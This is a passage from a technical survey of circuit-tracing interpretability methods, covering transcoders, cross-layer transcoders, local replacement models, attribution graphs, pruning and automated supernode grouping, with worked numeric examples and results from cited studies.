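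Grouping features with the same role partly solves this problem. Marks and colleagues did this when they summarised their circuits as noun detectors, clause detectors and verb promoters. Summing the scores in each group before applying a threshold would prevent the loss in the plural example. But people have to decide which features belong together, and grouping doesn't recover anything the dictionary doesn't represent.

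### Different dictionaries for the same model

SAE training starts from random values, and many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Two training runs can therefore give different features and circuits for the same model. The choice of training method adds further variation.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much this choice matters, using features that respond to a single word and its variants because these are the easiest to match between dictionaries. Deleting such a feature usually lowered the logit of its word, with a significant drop in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. But the size and persistence of the damage depended on the SAE family. In comparisons on the same base model, features from two families were hard to replace, whereas those from a third, LlamaScope,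 had local backups. After a LlamaScope feature was deleted, its word returned to within twice its original rank among the predictions 96–98% of the time.

This matters for circuits because a feature with a backup gets a low score on its own, as a backup head does. The same word could therefore have a node in a circuit built from one SAE family but not in a circuit built from another. Cho and colleagues recommend treating the SAE family as an experimental variable. They studied families of SAEs and the simplest features, so their results don't show how much whole circuits vary between training runs.

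### Edges that pass through an MLP

Even with a perfect dictionary, an edge that crosses an MLP depends on the neurons in between, so its score can change from prompt to prompt. If the path contains a single neuron that computes ReLU(u − 1), where u is the earlier feature's activation, the slope is 1 at u = 3 but 0 at u = 0.5, where the edge disappears. An average over many prompts would fall between 0 and 1 and might not match the slope on any of them.

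Neurons can also combine features in ways that separate edges don't show. If a neuron computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1.5), and each feature is either 0 or 1, the neuron is active only when both features are. The slope of its output with respect to each feature is 1 when both are active, which gives two ordinary edges in the graph, and 0 when only one is. Neither graph shows that the neuron requires both features.

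*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* instead learns the links between features with a method called CircuitLasso, which assumes that influence follows the order of the model's computation. Some of the resulting paths appear to run backwards, from an effect to its cause. Others are spurious, such as a link between a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst and a layer 12 feature for "-self". Learned links therefore need testing by intervention. A transcoder deals with the problem more directly by replacing the MLP's neurons.

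## Training transcoders and building a replacement model

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, one feature's direct contribution to a later one no longer depends on the neurons in between. Because the residual stream is a sum, the contribution is a simple product:

contribution = a · (d · e)

Here a is the earlier feature's activation, d is the direction it writes, and e is the direction the later feature reads. If d is (0.5, 1, 0) and e is (1, 0.2, 3), then d · e is 0.7. An activation of 4 contributes 2.8, and an activation of 1 contributes 0.7. Leaving normalisation aside, the factor of 0.7 is the same on every prompt because it depends only on the weights. The later feature activates if the contributions it receives add up to more than its threshold.

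Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, as did Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Dunefsky and colleagues explain the advantage with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching can show that this feature activates a later one on a particular sentence, but not whether an English surname would do the same. With the fixed factors, researchers can check this for every possible input feature at once. Dunefsky and colleagues also applied the same calculation to tokens, multiplying the direction a feature reads by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. One feature in GPT-2 small responded most to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could guess its meaning without looking at any text.

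Contributions can also pass through an attention head, and this step is linear too if the attention pattern is fixed. Ge and colleagues used this to study a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for opening brackets contributed 104% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the 1s and 314% at the 3. These shares exceed 100% because other contributions are negative, mainly those from a feature for closing brackets.

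### Training one transcoder per layer

To train a transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on ordinary text, recorded the inputs and outputs of an MLP, and minimised this loss:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

T(x) is the transcoder's output for input x, and aᵢ is the activation of feature i. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises the total activation, so training favours activating a feature only when this reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a larger error.

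The team trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as good as SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and error. They tried to interpret 50 random features of each type from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which type each was. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to favour either. However, they measured the damage to the model's predictions by replacing one MLP at a time. A circuit through the whole model requires replacing every MLP, so each transcoder's input also contains errors from the ones before it.

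### Features that write to several layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears as a feature in several layers. In many models the residual stream grows with depth, so the model has to keep rewriting information to stop later additions from obscuring it. A feature for "Copenhagen" in layer 1 may then feed another in layer 2, and so on, and each becomes a separate node.

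Ameisen and colleagues built the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge these repeated features. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

- x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ.
- E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix, whose rows are the directions that the layer's features read.
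- JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, it turns 0.4 into 0 and leaves 0.6 as it is.
- a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ.
- D(k→ℓ) is a decoder matrix, whose columns are the directions that features from layer k write to layer ℓ.
- ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer ℓ.

The third layer's predicted output, for example, is the sum of what features from layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. All the layers train together, with two losses added:

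reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers, and y(ℓ) is the original MLP's output. The second sum runs over every feature in every layer. ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all of feature i's output vectors, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Without ‖Dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by halving an activation and doubling the output vectors.

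The tanh function rises with its input and levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of active features. If c · ‖Dᵢ‖ is 1, the penalty is about 1 for one feature with an activation of 6 and about 2 for two features with activations of 3 each. The penalty that Dunefsky and colleagues used would be 6 in both cases.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest runs gave these results:

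| Model | Features | Training tokens | Normalised error | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | About 3 billion | About 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | About 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

The reconstruction error is an average over layers. In the 18-layer model, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token, so it is practical to examine the active ones. Larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had lower errors in both models, but a CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost twice the error of one for the 18-layer model, even with three times as many features.

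### Running the replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the prediction of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Attention works as usual. The CLT was trained only on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its input contains its own earlier errors, so they can compound.

For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This is a strong result for replacing every MLP at once, because if each of the 17 replaced MLPs (the first layer has none) had even an independent 4% chance of changing the prediction, the two models would agree only 0.96¹⁷, or 50%, of the time.

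The team took short test prompts from a public text collection and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removed easy cases, such as the end of a common phrase, which the replacement would probably also get right. The match rate may therefore be higher on unfiltered text, but the filter also removed the original model's wrong answers, and we don't know how often the replacement would reproduce those. Matching the top token is also a loose test, since the other tokens' probabilities could all differ.

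Errors can build up as more layers are replaced. Chatzoudis (2026) used CLTs to replace activations at the image-patch positions of a 12-layer vision transformer that classifies images. Replacing them in the last two layers changed 2.5% of the model's predictions, while replacing them in all twelve changed 35.2%.

### Correcting the model for one prompt

A replacement that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

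1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the numbers that normalisation divides the residual stream by.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT, but use the saved attention patterns and normalisation numbers instead of recomputing them.
3. At every layer and token position, add an error correction equal to the original MLP's output minus the CLT's prediction.

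Like the error terms in an SAE feature circuit, the corrections restore the original values exactly, so the next layer gets the same input as in the original model. That layer's attention heads also use the same patterns and produce the same outputs. The same is true of every later layer, so the final logits match.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds, so the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions from tokens, earlier features and error corrections. These contributions become the edges of an attribution graph. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended where it did.

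### Why an exact match is weak evidence

The local replacement model matches the original by construction, regardless of the CLT's quality. It would match even if the CLT had no features, because the corrections would then supply the entire output of every MLP.

The corrections are also fixed numbers that apply to only one prompt. Suppose an MLP computes 3 × ReLU(x − 1), and the transcoder has learned 1.2x instead. On a prompt where x is 2, the MLP outputs 3 and the transcoder 2.4, so the correction is 0.6. If a researcher then raises x to 3, the MLP outputs 6, but the local replacement outputs 3.6 + 0.6 = 4.2. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point and becomes less accurate further away.

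Even a CLT with no error on ordinary text could work differently from the original model. Suppose layer 1 of the original model writes "Copenhagen" to the residual stream, and layer 2 reads it and writes "Denmark". A single CLT feature in layer 1 could write "Copenhagen" at layer 1 and "Denmark" at layer 2. The outputs would always agree, but the graph would lack the step from city to country. If a researcher erased "Copenhagen" between the two layers, the original model would stop writing "Denmark" and the replacement would not. Training on each layer's output and on varied text should help keep the two models similar, but it can't rule out this kind of shortcut. Researchers therefore have to change features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

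### What training costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the GPU time needed to train a CLT for two of Google's open models, assuming that each H100 GPU runs at half its maximum speed.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | About 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | About 3,844 |

Training the larger CLT takes about 18 times as much compute because it has roughly six times as many weights and trains on three times as many tokens. Most of the weights are in the decoders. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a feature in the first layer has 26 output vectors and a feature in the last has one. The average is 13.5 vectors per feature, and each vector has 2,304 numbers. With the encoder included, this gives about 67 billion weights, far more than Gemma 2 2B has.

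The estimates may be optimistic for other groups. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, whereas the same arithmetic would take about 20 GPU-hours at the efficiency Ameisen and colleagues assumed. The saved activations would also have filled about 20 terabytes of storage, but compression reduced this to around 4, with some loss of precision.

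Researchers only need to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) once for each model and can then use it on any number of prompts. By contrast, Edge Pruning needed about 1,120 GPU-hours to find each circuit in CodeLlama-13B.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders at equal cost

With the same number of features, a CLT has as many encoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders, but its number of decoder weights is larger by a factor of about half the number of layers in the model. In an 18-layer model, that is roughly nine times as many. For a fair comparison, the per-layer transcoders therefore need more features, so that both take the same amount of computation to train.

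On this basis, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute, but a CLT needs far fewer features to reach the same performance. With equal numbers of features, CLTs matched the original model's next token more often and gave shorter paths from input to output. Software that decodes only active features could increase the CLTs' advantage, because more of their computation goes to decoding. Draye and colleagues have since written such software.

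The case for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is weaker if faithfulness matters more than compact graphs. A CLT can merge a chain of similar features into one, which makes the graph easier to read, but some of the merged steps may really occur in the model, and merging them can hide how it works. Per-layer transcoders are also easier to train, partly because CLT training sends much more data between GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues, who use CLTs, expect other groups to get interesting results with per-layer transcoders, or even with neurons.

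### Open tools and dictionaries

Few researchers now need to train a dictionary before studying a circuit. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that builds attribution graphs for open models. Members of the company's fellowship programme developed it, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can make graphs without writing code. The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

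The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) takes a model, a compatible set of already trained transcoders and a prompt, then computes the graph, displays it and lets the user change features to test it. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues report using it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Since the transcoders are often much larger than the model, the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

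PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the listing for version 0.5.0 on Python's package index, includes dictionaries for these models:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Not listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Not listed | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Not listed |

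The Gemma 2 transcoders came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes a successor for Gemma 3 that also includes CLTs. Hansen's LessWrong post links to open CLTs for Qwen3 that work with circuit-tracer. He also tried a different sparsity penalty, which summed the lengths of a feature's output vectors across layers. It had little effect on the distribution of active features across layers, and it made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

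*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) links to CLT training code alongside a joint post on circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. CLT-Forge combines training with automatic feature descriptions and a graph viewer, and uses circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. Its CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, so the error corrections still account for a substantial part.

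### Extending the method to images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4B-it, which accepts both images and text. The model turns each image into 256 vectors and processes them alongside the text tokens, so the same transcoders work on both. The team trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers on a mixture of plain text, captioned images and questions about images. They kept only the 48 most active features at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100s.

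Labelling the features was harder than for text, because an image position doesn't correspond to a readable word. The researchers used maps of where the image encoder attends, but these sometimes missed the relevant part of the picture. Computing the activations needed to interpret about 1,000 features in a single graph took another 20 GPU-hours.

In one experiment, the team gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". They suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and activated features from a matching graph for Earth. The later features and the answer changed to ones related to Earth. They also found many near-duplicate visual features in their graphs, which suggests that a CLT might be useful.

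The results cover one model, and the researchers grouped the features and judged the effects of interventions by hand. They ran the interventions on the model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders. The Mars experiment therefore shows that the features control the replacement model's answer, but the original model might respond differently to the same interventions.

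## Computing, pruning and reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph records the contributions to each feature as weighted edges, so a researcher can start at the predicted word and follow the edges with the largest weights back to the prompt. Because the full graph is far too large to read, much of the work is deciding what to leave out and which features to treat as a single step.

### Nodes and edge weights

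The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues contain four kinds of node:

- Token nodes hold the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt.
- Feature nodes each stand for one active feature at one token position.
- Error nodes hold the error corrections for each layer and position.
- Output nodes hold the logits of possible next tokens.

Tokens and error nodes have only outgoing edges. The graph therefore can't explain where an error node's value came from.

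The weight of an edge from feature s to a later feature t is:

weight(s → t) = a · Σ d(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e

- a is the activation of s.
- d(ℓ) is the decoder vector that s writes at layer ℓ. The sum runs over every layer where s writes before t reads.
- J(ℓ) is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the position of s and layer ℓ affects the stream where t reads it.
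- e is the encoder vector of t, the direction it reads.

The Jacobian sums the contributions of all routes from s to t through attention heads and the residual stream. The residual stream carries the vector forward unchanged, while each head multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's value and output matrices. The calculation freezes attention and normalisation, as in the local replacement model. It also holds the MLP outputs constant, because routes through an MLP appear elsewhere in the graph as paths through other features.

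Suppose a layer 1 feature has an activation of 4 on the token "Dallas", and its only route to a layer 3 feature on the last token is through a layer 3 head that gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5. The layer 1 feature writes one vector at layer 1 and another at layer 2. After the head's value and output matrices are applied, these vectors have dot products of 0.6 and 0.2 with the direction that the layer 3 feature reads. The edge weight is 4 × 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.6.

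Leaving out constant terms, the weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, its value before the threshold is applied. If the later feature's other edges are 0.7, −0.5 and 0.2, adding the 1.6 from "Dallas" gives a pre-activation of 2.0, so the feature is active with a threshold of 0.5. Without the "Dallas" edge, the pre-activation would be 0.4 and the feature would switch off. Its activation would fall from 2.0 to 0, a larger change than the edge's weight of 1.6. The edges therefore account exactly for a feature's value on this prompt, but removing one can change the feature's activation by more than that edge's weight.

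One backward pass from a feature gives the weights of all its incoming edges. Every active feature needs its own pass, so compute grows in proportion to their number. With the largest cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), a ten-token prompt takes about 880 backward passes on the 18-layer model and about 2,350 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Edge attribution patching needs only one pass because it measures every edge by its effect on the same metric.

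To save computation, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph backwards from the output. They compute the edges into the output nodes, then the edges into whichever features have the most influence so far, and stop when they have covered enough features.

### Influence over all paths

Most features affect the output through other features, so a direct edge to the output is a poor measure of a feature's importance. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate influence along every path. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide by the total for the receiving node, so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The matrix A holds these shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and so on:

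B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and B holds the total influence of each node on every other. The graph has no loops, so the series ends at the length of the longest path.

An example graph has two tokens (E1 and E2), two features (F1 and F2), an error node R and an output Y. F1 receives 0.75 of its input from E1 and 0.25 from E2. F2 receives 0.5 from F1 and 0.5 from R. Y receives 0.75 from F2 and 0.25 from F1.

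| Node | Calculation | Influence on Y |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.625 |
| R | 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.375 |
| E1 | 0.75 × 0.625 | 0.469 |
| E2 | 0.25 × 0.625 | 0.156 |

All influence on Y starts at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the share that starts at tokens, here 0.469 + 0.156 = 0.625.

The graph completeness score averages the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes. Y and F1 receive nothing directly from R, so their shares are 1, while the share for F2 is 0.5. If Y has a weight of 1 and the features are weighted by their influence, the score is (1 + 0.625 + 0.75 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.625 + 0.75) = 0.84. This score penalizes errors less than the replacement score does, because it counts an error only at the nodes the error feeds directly, whereas the replacement score treats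 every path that starts at an error as unexplained.

Both scores ignore the signs of the edges. If a feature receives 5 from one node and −4 from another, the nodes get 56% and 44% of the credit, although the feature's pre-activation is only 1. Influence measures how much a node takes part in the computation, and researchers have to return to the original edge weights to see whether the node supports or opposes the answer.

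### Pruning

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output, and keep those at the top until they account for 80% of the total. If four features have influences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, this keeps the first two.
2. Recalculate influence on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of the receiving node's input multiplied by that node's influence, and keep the top edges until they account for 98% of the total.

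These settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The team chose the thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

Pruning also lowers the scores, because a deleted node counts as an error. The table shows the trade-off on one prompt, which asks for an invented acronym.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
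|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04, but removing another 28 from the default graph lowers it by 0.12. Even the default graph leaves about 30% of the weighted inputs unexplained, so a tidy graph may omit much of the computation.

Training a transcoder with fewer active features would also give a smaller graph. In a joint post from several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared this approach with pruning on GPT-2 and found that combining them worked best. They estimate that a transcoder should have 5 to 10 times as many active features as the researcher wants to keep after pruning.

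### Path length and the choice of transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from a CLT with graphs from per-layer transcoders, both with 10 million features. The path lengths below come from example graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the expected completion is "Denmark". The scores come from graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via", where the expected completion is "telephone".

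| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Graph completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The graph completeness scores are almost the same, so the two kinds of transcoder lose similar amounts of input at each node. The gap in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length, since a longer path has more places where error nodes can contribute. If 80% of the input survives each step, about 60% is left after 2.3 steps, while at 78% per step about 40% is left after 3.7 steps. These estimates are close to the actual scores, although they combine numbers from different prompts.

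On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT merged them into features in layer 1, which helps because one missing feature in a long chain can cut off everything before it. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT graph left this out, although it may happen in the original model.

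In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2, even with about the same number of weights, though the gap was not dramatic. In another test, they trained a set of transcoders further so that the replacement model would predict the same tokens as GPT-2. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore get better at imitating the original while its graphs explain slightly less.

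### Reading the graph for an invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably had to construct the acronym.

Reading backwards from the output, the researchers found features that promote "DAG" as a whole. These receive input from features that promote a letter in a particular position, such as D in the first or A in the second. Attention heads connect each letter feature to features for the matching word, so the main paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through their initials to the answer. The word features also have direct edges to the output, and these edges pass through attention heads but no other features.

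Other features are active because the text is inside an acronym, or inside one that already starts with N. They also support the answer, and may help the model avoid repeating the N. The word "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

### From Dallas to Austin

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it might work out the state first or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of both in the attribution graph:

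- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that promote "Austin".
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also support "Austin".
- A shortcut runs from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

The graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" has the same structure, with California and Sacramento in place of Texas and Austin. Interventions on the original model supported the two-step explanation. The joint post reports both the two-step path and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B as well, so the pattern is not specific to one company's model.

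Many graphs are much less informative. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. One failure was a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

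### Grouping features into supernodes

Labels such as "Texas" and "say Austin" usually refer to a group of several features, which researchers call a supernode. In the acronym graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Their differences don't matter here because all three feed the same later nodes, and the acronym uses only the initial D.

Feature splitting makes some grouping necessary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some, and features became more specific as the CLT grew.

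Which features to group depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features because they respond to similar text, and sometimes because they promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. A feature in the group may also have unrelated uses. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, they included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, because its response to the name mattered for that prompt.

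The weight from one supernode to a later one is an average of the share of input that each member of the later supernode receives from the earlier one. Members that get more of their input from outside their own group count for more. Suppose one member gets 80% of its input from outside the group, including 40% from the earlier supernode, and another gets 20% from outside, including 10% from the earlier supernode. The weight is (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.34, compared with a simple average of 0.25. This weighting stops a chain of near-duplicate features from hiding influence from outside the group.

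The labels can also be wrong. Arithmetic features are unusually easy to check, because researchers can run every two-digit addition and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature they had labeled as detecting sums ending in 5 was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The numbers that appeared after the feature was active in ordinary text had misled them. Such mistakes are presumably harder to notice in features for vaguer concepts, because researchers can't test every relevant input.

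### Automated grouping

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues had tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or by their edges, but neither method could produce all the groups they needed.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. A language model writes four or five of these probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where each feature is most active and uses fixed rules to assign it one of four roles:

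- It responds to one particular word.
- It responds to several related words.
- It is active across much of the text, which may indicate a relationship or context.
- It is active just before a particular word, which suggests that it promotes that word.

For example, one feature is most active on "is" in the original Dallas prompt, which isn't enough to tell what it does. Across the probe prompts, it is most active on "is", "the" and "as", usually shortly before "capital", so the method labels it "say capital". The method then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode.

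For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes. The table compares these supernodes with a published human annotation of the same prompt. In these scores, only features in a supernode count as explained.

| Grouping | Features | Supernodes | Graph completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

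The automated groups cover more of the computation than the human annotation does, but they contain about 22 times as many features, so the explanation is much longer.

Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the groups could change the model's answer. They took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state and its capital, and activated the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The answer changed to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 states with the automated groups and for 38 with the human-made ones. Random features never produced "Austin", and features chosen only for their high influence produced it at most six times, which suggests that the grouping captured more than general importance.

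A difference of two states is too small to show that either kind of group is better, and the test used human groups only for Dallas. The test also counted a swap as successful if any combination of city, state and capital features worked at a suitable strength. Activating features that promote "Austin" could be enough on its own, so a successful swap doesn't show that the method identified the Texas step correctly.

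Across all pairs of states, the automated groups produced the intended answer 72.8% of the time. The rates were 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. Random features succeeded no more than 7.6% of the time on any of these tasks. All four tasks involve recalling two linked facts, so it is unclear how well the rules would work on other kinds of prompt. Birardi and Paulo also didn't measure how sensitive the groups are to the thresholds in their rules.

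*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups units by what they do in the graph. It calculates how much each token in the prompt contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each possible output. It combines the two similarities between a pair of neurons with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low, so neurons are grouped only if they are similar in both respects. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, give 0.32, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5.

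The method counts negative similarities as zero, so it tends to put neurons that push the output in opposite directions into separate groups. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions about state capitals, at most 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output considered, compared with 10–14% for k-means, a standard clustering method. Researchers still have to choose the number of groups.

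Patel and colleagues tried the simpler approach of giving a language model short descriptions of the features and asking it to group them. It found a supernode for the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Each graph cost about 5 cents when heavily pruned and 60 cents when it had around 585 features.

The groups also did well on a test of how clearly they could be described. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model picked the feature that belonged to the group 81% of the time for automated groups built from the 50 most influential features, and 67% of the time for human groups. The test probably favours the automated method because that method forms groups from the same kind of description, whereas a person may group features with different descriptions because they play the same role on the prompt. The automated method does not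 use the graph's edges or the positions of its features, and on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to show the known steps.

When annotation takes few resources, researchers can search for graphs worth studying. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia and used a language model to select ten for people to check. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River", so it may have been preparing to name a river before it wrote "Fork".

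### What the graph adds to an ACDC subgraph

The nodes of an attribution graph, like those of a sparse feature circuit, have candidate meanings, so a connection that ACDC shows as one head feeding another might appear as a step from "Dallas" to "Texas". These meanings are still hypotheses, and the edge weights describe the replacement model, whereas ACDC tests its edges by ablating them in the original model.

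An attribution graph gives the strength and sign of each edge, while an ACDC subgraph shows only whether the edge is present. When the 18-layer model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. General sports features support both answers. A reader can therefore tell which features lead the model to name a sport and which lead it to choose basketball.

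ACDC also produces one subgraph for a whole set of prompts, while each attribution graph covers a single prompt. A single-prompt graph can therefore show researchers a shortcut or an unusual step that an average might hide. But the joint post describes these graphs as "execution traces", or records of one run, rather than general algorithms. A graph for 57 + 39 can show how the model reached that sum, but to learn how it adds other numbers, researchers have to compare many graphs or look for connections that stay the same across prompts.

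## Explaining attention and generalising beyond one prompt

The basic attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, shows only active features, and covers a single prompt. On some prompts, these limits hide the step researchers most want to understand.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

A head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, form its QK circuit. Its value and output matrices, which determine what information it moves, form its OV circuit. An attribution graph freezes the attention patterns, so it traces only the OV circuits.

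Ameisen and colleagues give two examples where this makes their graphs nearly useless. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the "Sally" logit, which shows only that the model copied the name. It doesn't show how the model matched the second "Aunt" to the first and found the name that followed. Researchers had already explained this step in two-layer models without MLPs, so the newer method explains less on this prompt than older methods did in those models.

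The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph connects features for "B" to the answer "B", but doesn't show how the model chose 1945. By inspecting the model further, the team found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features affect the answer. The team could only guess how they directed attention.

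### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

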